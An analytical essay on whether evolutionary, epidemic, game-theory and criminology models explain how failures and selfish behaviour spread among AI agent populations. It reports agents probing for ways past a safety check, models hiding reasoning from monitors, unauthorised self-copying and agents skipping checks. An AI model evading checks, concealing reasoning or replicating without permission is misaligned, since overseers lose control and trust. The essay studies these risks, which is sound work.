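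Developers can replace a whole population of agents overnight by switching to a new model, which may be safer or more dangerous than the old one. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, infers from the history of life that AI is likely to advance incrementally. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that engineers who partly understand a technology can make much larger leaps than evolution usually does.

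Finally, AI agents can plan around a control before they meet it, which a virus cannot do. The agents in July spent days looking for a way past a second check that OpenAI was not running. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) cites experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. It also draws on a standard caution in crime prevention, that blocking one route can lead offenders to another. A company that tests a control before agents have had time to adapt may therefore overestimate how well it protects. But foresight can also reduce the risk, because an agent can recognise that a plan is harmful and refuse to join.

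### What overseers can do that epidemiologists cannot

A biological model of how failures spread among AI agents makes the risk look larger than it is if it leaves out what operators can do to intervene. Operators can pause a population of agents or restore it to an earlier state, which epidemiologists can't do with people. They can also read what an agent received just before it failed. Shared weights mean that one claim can convince every agent, but they also let operators protect every copy at once with a single patch.

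These advantages depend on controlling the computers and the model. If agents run an open-weight model on stolen computers, the model's developer may have no logs and no way to stop them.

### What natural selection needs

According to evolutionary arguments, the character of a population can also change over time without anyone intending it. Natural selection needs variation among individuals, inheritance (later individuals resemble earlier ones) and differential reproduction (some variants leave more copies than others). The biologist Richard Lewontin formulated these conditions, and none of them requires genes.

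Suppose half of 100 agents skip safety checks, which makes them faster. Companies make three copies of each fast agent and one of each careful agent, then retire the originals. The new population has 150 fast agents and 50 careful ones, so the share that skips checks rises from 50% to 75%. The Price equation divides such a change into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{E(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

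Here $z$ is 1 for an agent that skips checks and 0 for one that does not, $w$ is its number of copies, and $\Delta z$ is the average difference in $z$ between the copies and the original. A bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is 0.25 in this example. The second is the effect of changes between original and copy. If the developer retrains a third of the fast copies to carry out the checks, the second term is −0.25, which offsets the effect of selection and keeps the share of agents that skip checks at 50%.

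People use "selection" for several different processes in AI. In a market, customers choose among products and companies imitate the successful ones. This meets Lewontin's conditions, although companies borrow so freely from competitors that lines of descent mix.

During training, reinforcement adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and no agent has to survive or reproduce. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who holds that selection here operates on parameters, architectures and procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures." Training can still produce cheating, and the remedy is to change what the training rewards.

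Running agents can also copy techniques from one another. The technique then reproduces, and if written down, it can outlast every agent that used it. The agents themselves evolve in the biological sense only if they produce new agents that resemble them and if their traits affect how many they produce.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose checking deployments for five properties: whether agents can start new instances, whether prompts, memories or tools persist, how these change, what pressures favour some variants, and which outside systems the agents can reach. Developers would also keep lineage records so that an auditor could trace a harmful variant through later versions.

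### Does selection favour selfish agents?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection probably favours selfish AI agents. By "selfish" he means behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. AI systems vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and companies copy the successful ones, so Lewontin's conditions for natural selection hold. Competition then pushes companies to give more decisions to the agents that perform best. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break the law, so it will tend to do better and spread.

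In biology, altruism can evolve when animals help relatives or return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms would protect people from AI systems that are more capable than humans and no longer need them. A few careful developers would not solve the problem, because less altruistic agents could outcompete the ones they build.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders have produced docile dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. They argue that Hendrycks's conclusion depends on blind selection, while people still decide which AI systems to build and release. Competition doesn't always reward danger, either. Airlines became safer while competing for passengers, helped by regulation and the cost of accidents. They concede that AI is harder to understand and regulate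 than aircraft, that a domesticated system can be dangerous if its breeders want a weapon, and that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But they worry that the first could turn into the second. Boudry quotes their main objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Many people can copy and modify open-weight models, so no single breeder is in charge. Developers also select for cognitive capacity, which narrows the cognitive gap that lets people stay in control. And imperfect containment favours the agents best able to evade it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

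Boudry answers that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, and that chess programs became superhuman without becoming harder to control. The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent with internet access can act on other people's computers. Boudry's comparison with computer viruses is closer. Defenders have fought viruses for decades without a lasting catastrophe, though ordinary viruses can't devise new attacks the way capable agents can.

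*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) adds that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. A fault that appears once in 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of being missed in 1,000 tests, yet it would appear about 100 times in a million tasks. Boudry replies that dog breeders also worked without understanding genetics. But unlike dogs, AI systems can be put to work as a million identical copies at once.

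Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution, but it could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

Self-replicating programs do not always become selfish. *Evolvable AI* reports that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism in simple digital systems. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), however, self-replicating programs settled on non-destructive strategies, including when they had to earn energy by solving tasks together. The environment evidently matters, although simple programs are weak evidence about language models.

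The July incident doesn't settle the dispute, because people launched those agents and the misconduct had more to do with training and impossible tasks than with competition to reproduce. But it shows that agents can cause serious harm even when humans do the "breeding", so ruling out blind selection would remove only one source of danger.

### When an analogy becomes policy

A similar argument arose in finance in 2011, when Haldane and May drew lessons for bank regulation from food webs and epidemics. The physicist Neil Johnson objected in the same issue of *Nature*, in *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, that small changes in what counts as a node, a link or an infection can turn a stable model into an unstable one. Market participants and their connections can also change within moments, and standard models of food webs and epidemics do not account for this. Johnson wanted researchers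 to test such models rigorously against financial data before anyone based policy on them, and to state how far the results depended on the assumptions.

Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets* reported that Haldane and May had already called their models "deliberately oversimplified" and acknowledged major differences between banks and ecosystems. With these caveats, they conceded part of Johnson's point but didn't provide the missing tests. The economist Thomas Lux, writing alongside Johnson, defended the approach, arguing that regulators had studied banks one at a time and neglected how they affected one another. Lux also wanted better data on how banks were connected.

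The same problem arises when someone counts agents. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, an orchestrator and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. The critical size in their example is 463 units, or 4,630 agents if each orchestrator has nine subagents. A laboratory that counted every subagent separately would reach 463 with only about 46 units and wrongly think it had crossed the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka also assume that the mix of models, tools and budgets stays the same as a population grows, so adding a different kind of agent could change the result.

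### Would other models fit better?

Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, accounts for foresight, which epidemic models leave out. It can explain why two sellers' agents might keep prices high, or how an agent's behaviour could change if it expects an inspection. But the analyst has to specify each agent's goals, and agents on OpenAI's message board took on new goals from one another. *Tapes Together Strong* points out that standard evolutionary game theory also treats replication as an external process, whereas a program has to use computing resources to copy itself.

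Models of organisations explain more of what happened in July. Lemieux and Abouzeid compared 11 families of theories, mostly from criminology, with 18 incidents involving AI agents. According to one of the three that fitted best, people "innovate" when they have a strong goal but no legitimate way to reach it. This suggests giving agents achievable tasks and an approved way to stop and report that they are stuck. Safety science, which also fitted well, focuses on ignored warnings and gaps between layers of protection.

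These theories were written to explain people, who have careers, emotions and one body each. The incidents are also a biased sample. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied cases in which agents broke rules and someone disclosed it, so the sample can't show how many agents with blocked goals simply stopped. In one UK AI Security Institute evaluation they describe, agents with internet access took unsanctioned actions in only 10 of 122 runs.

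Distributed computing, the study of computers that work together over a network, fits best when the problem is a lost message, a duplicate payment or an outdated record. One standard result is that, without signed messages, a group can reach agreement despite *f* arbitrarily faulty computers only if it has at least 3*f* + 1 members. A group of ten can therefore reach agreement even if three are faulty. That guarantee is of little use if all ten are AI agents that share a model and make the same mistake. The theory also offers little help with a message that arrives intact, with a valid signature, and persuades its recipient of something false.

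### A prediction that could fail

Researchers could test the assumption that agents react independently. They would first measure how often agents in small groups adopt harmless false claims, then forecast how far new claims will spread in a larger group. Suppose they plant 50 claims, one at a time, with the same contact and adoption rates as before (four contacts and 20%). If agents react independently, about 20 claims should stop at the first agent, and hardly any should reach most of the group. If copies react alike, about 40 should stop at the first agent and about 10 should reach nearly every agent. The average adoption rate is the same in both cases, so measuring only the average would miss the difference.

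Simple epidemic models did not do well in the closest existing test. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) tracked alarm spreading from one agent through a simulated evacuation and compared the results with two epidemic models, one in which recovered individuals are immune and one in which they can be affected again. Neither model matched both phases of the spread with a single pair of rates, and the model with immunity was typically off by about 13 percentage points. The study fitted the rates to a curve it had already observed, which is an easier test than forecasting.

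They also found no evidence that alarm needed a critical mass to spread. Crawley and Tanaka's critical size concerns growth in the number of agents, so this finding doesn't refute it. Crawley and Tanaka's theory would fail if larger groups were no better at adding members. They cite a study in which success rates rose with the number of agents, up to 1,024, but the agents in that study were reproducing software, not adding agents.
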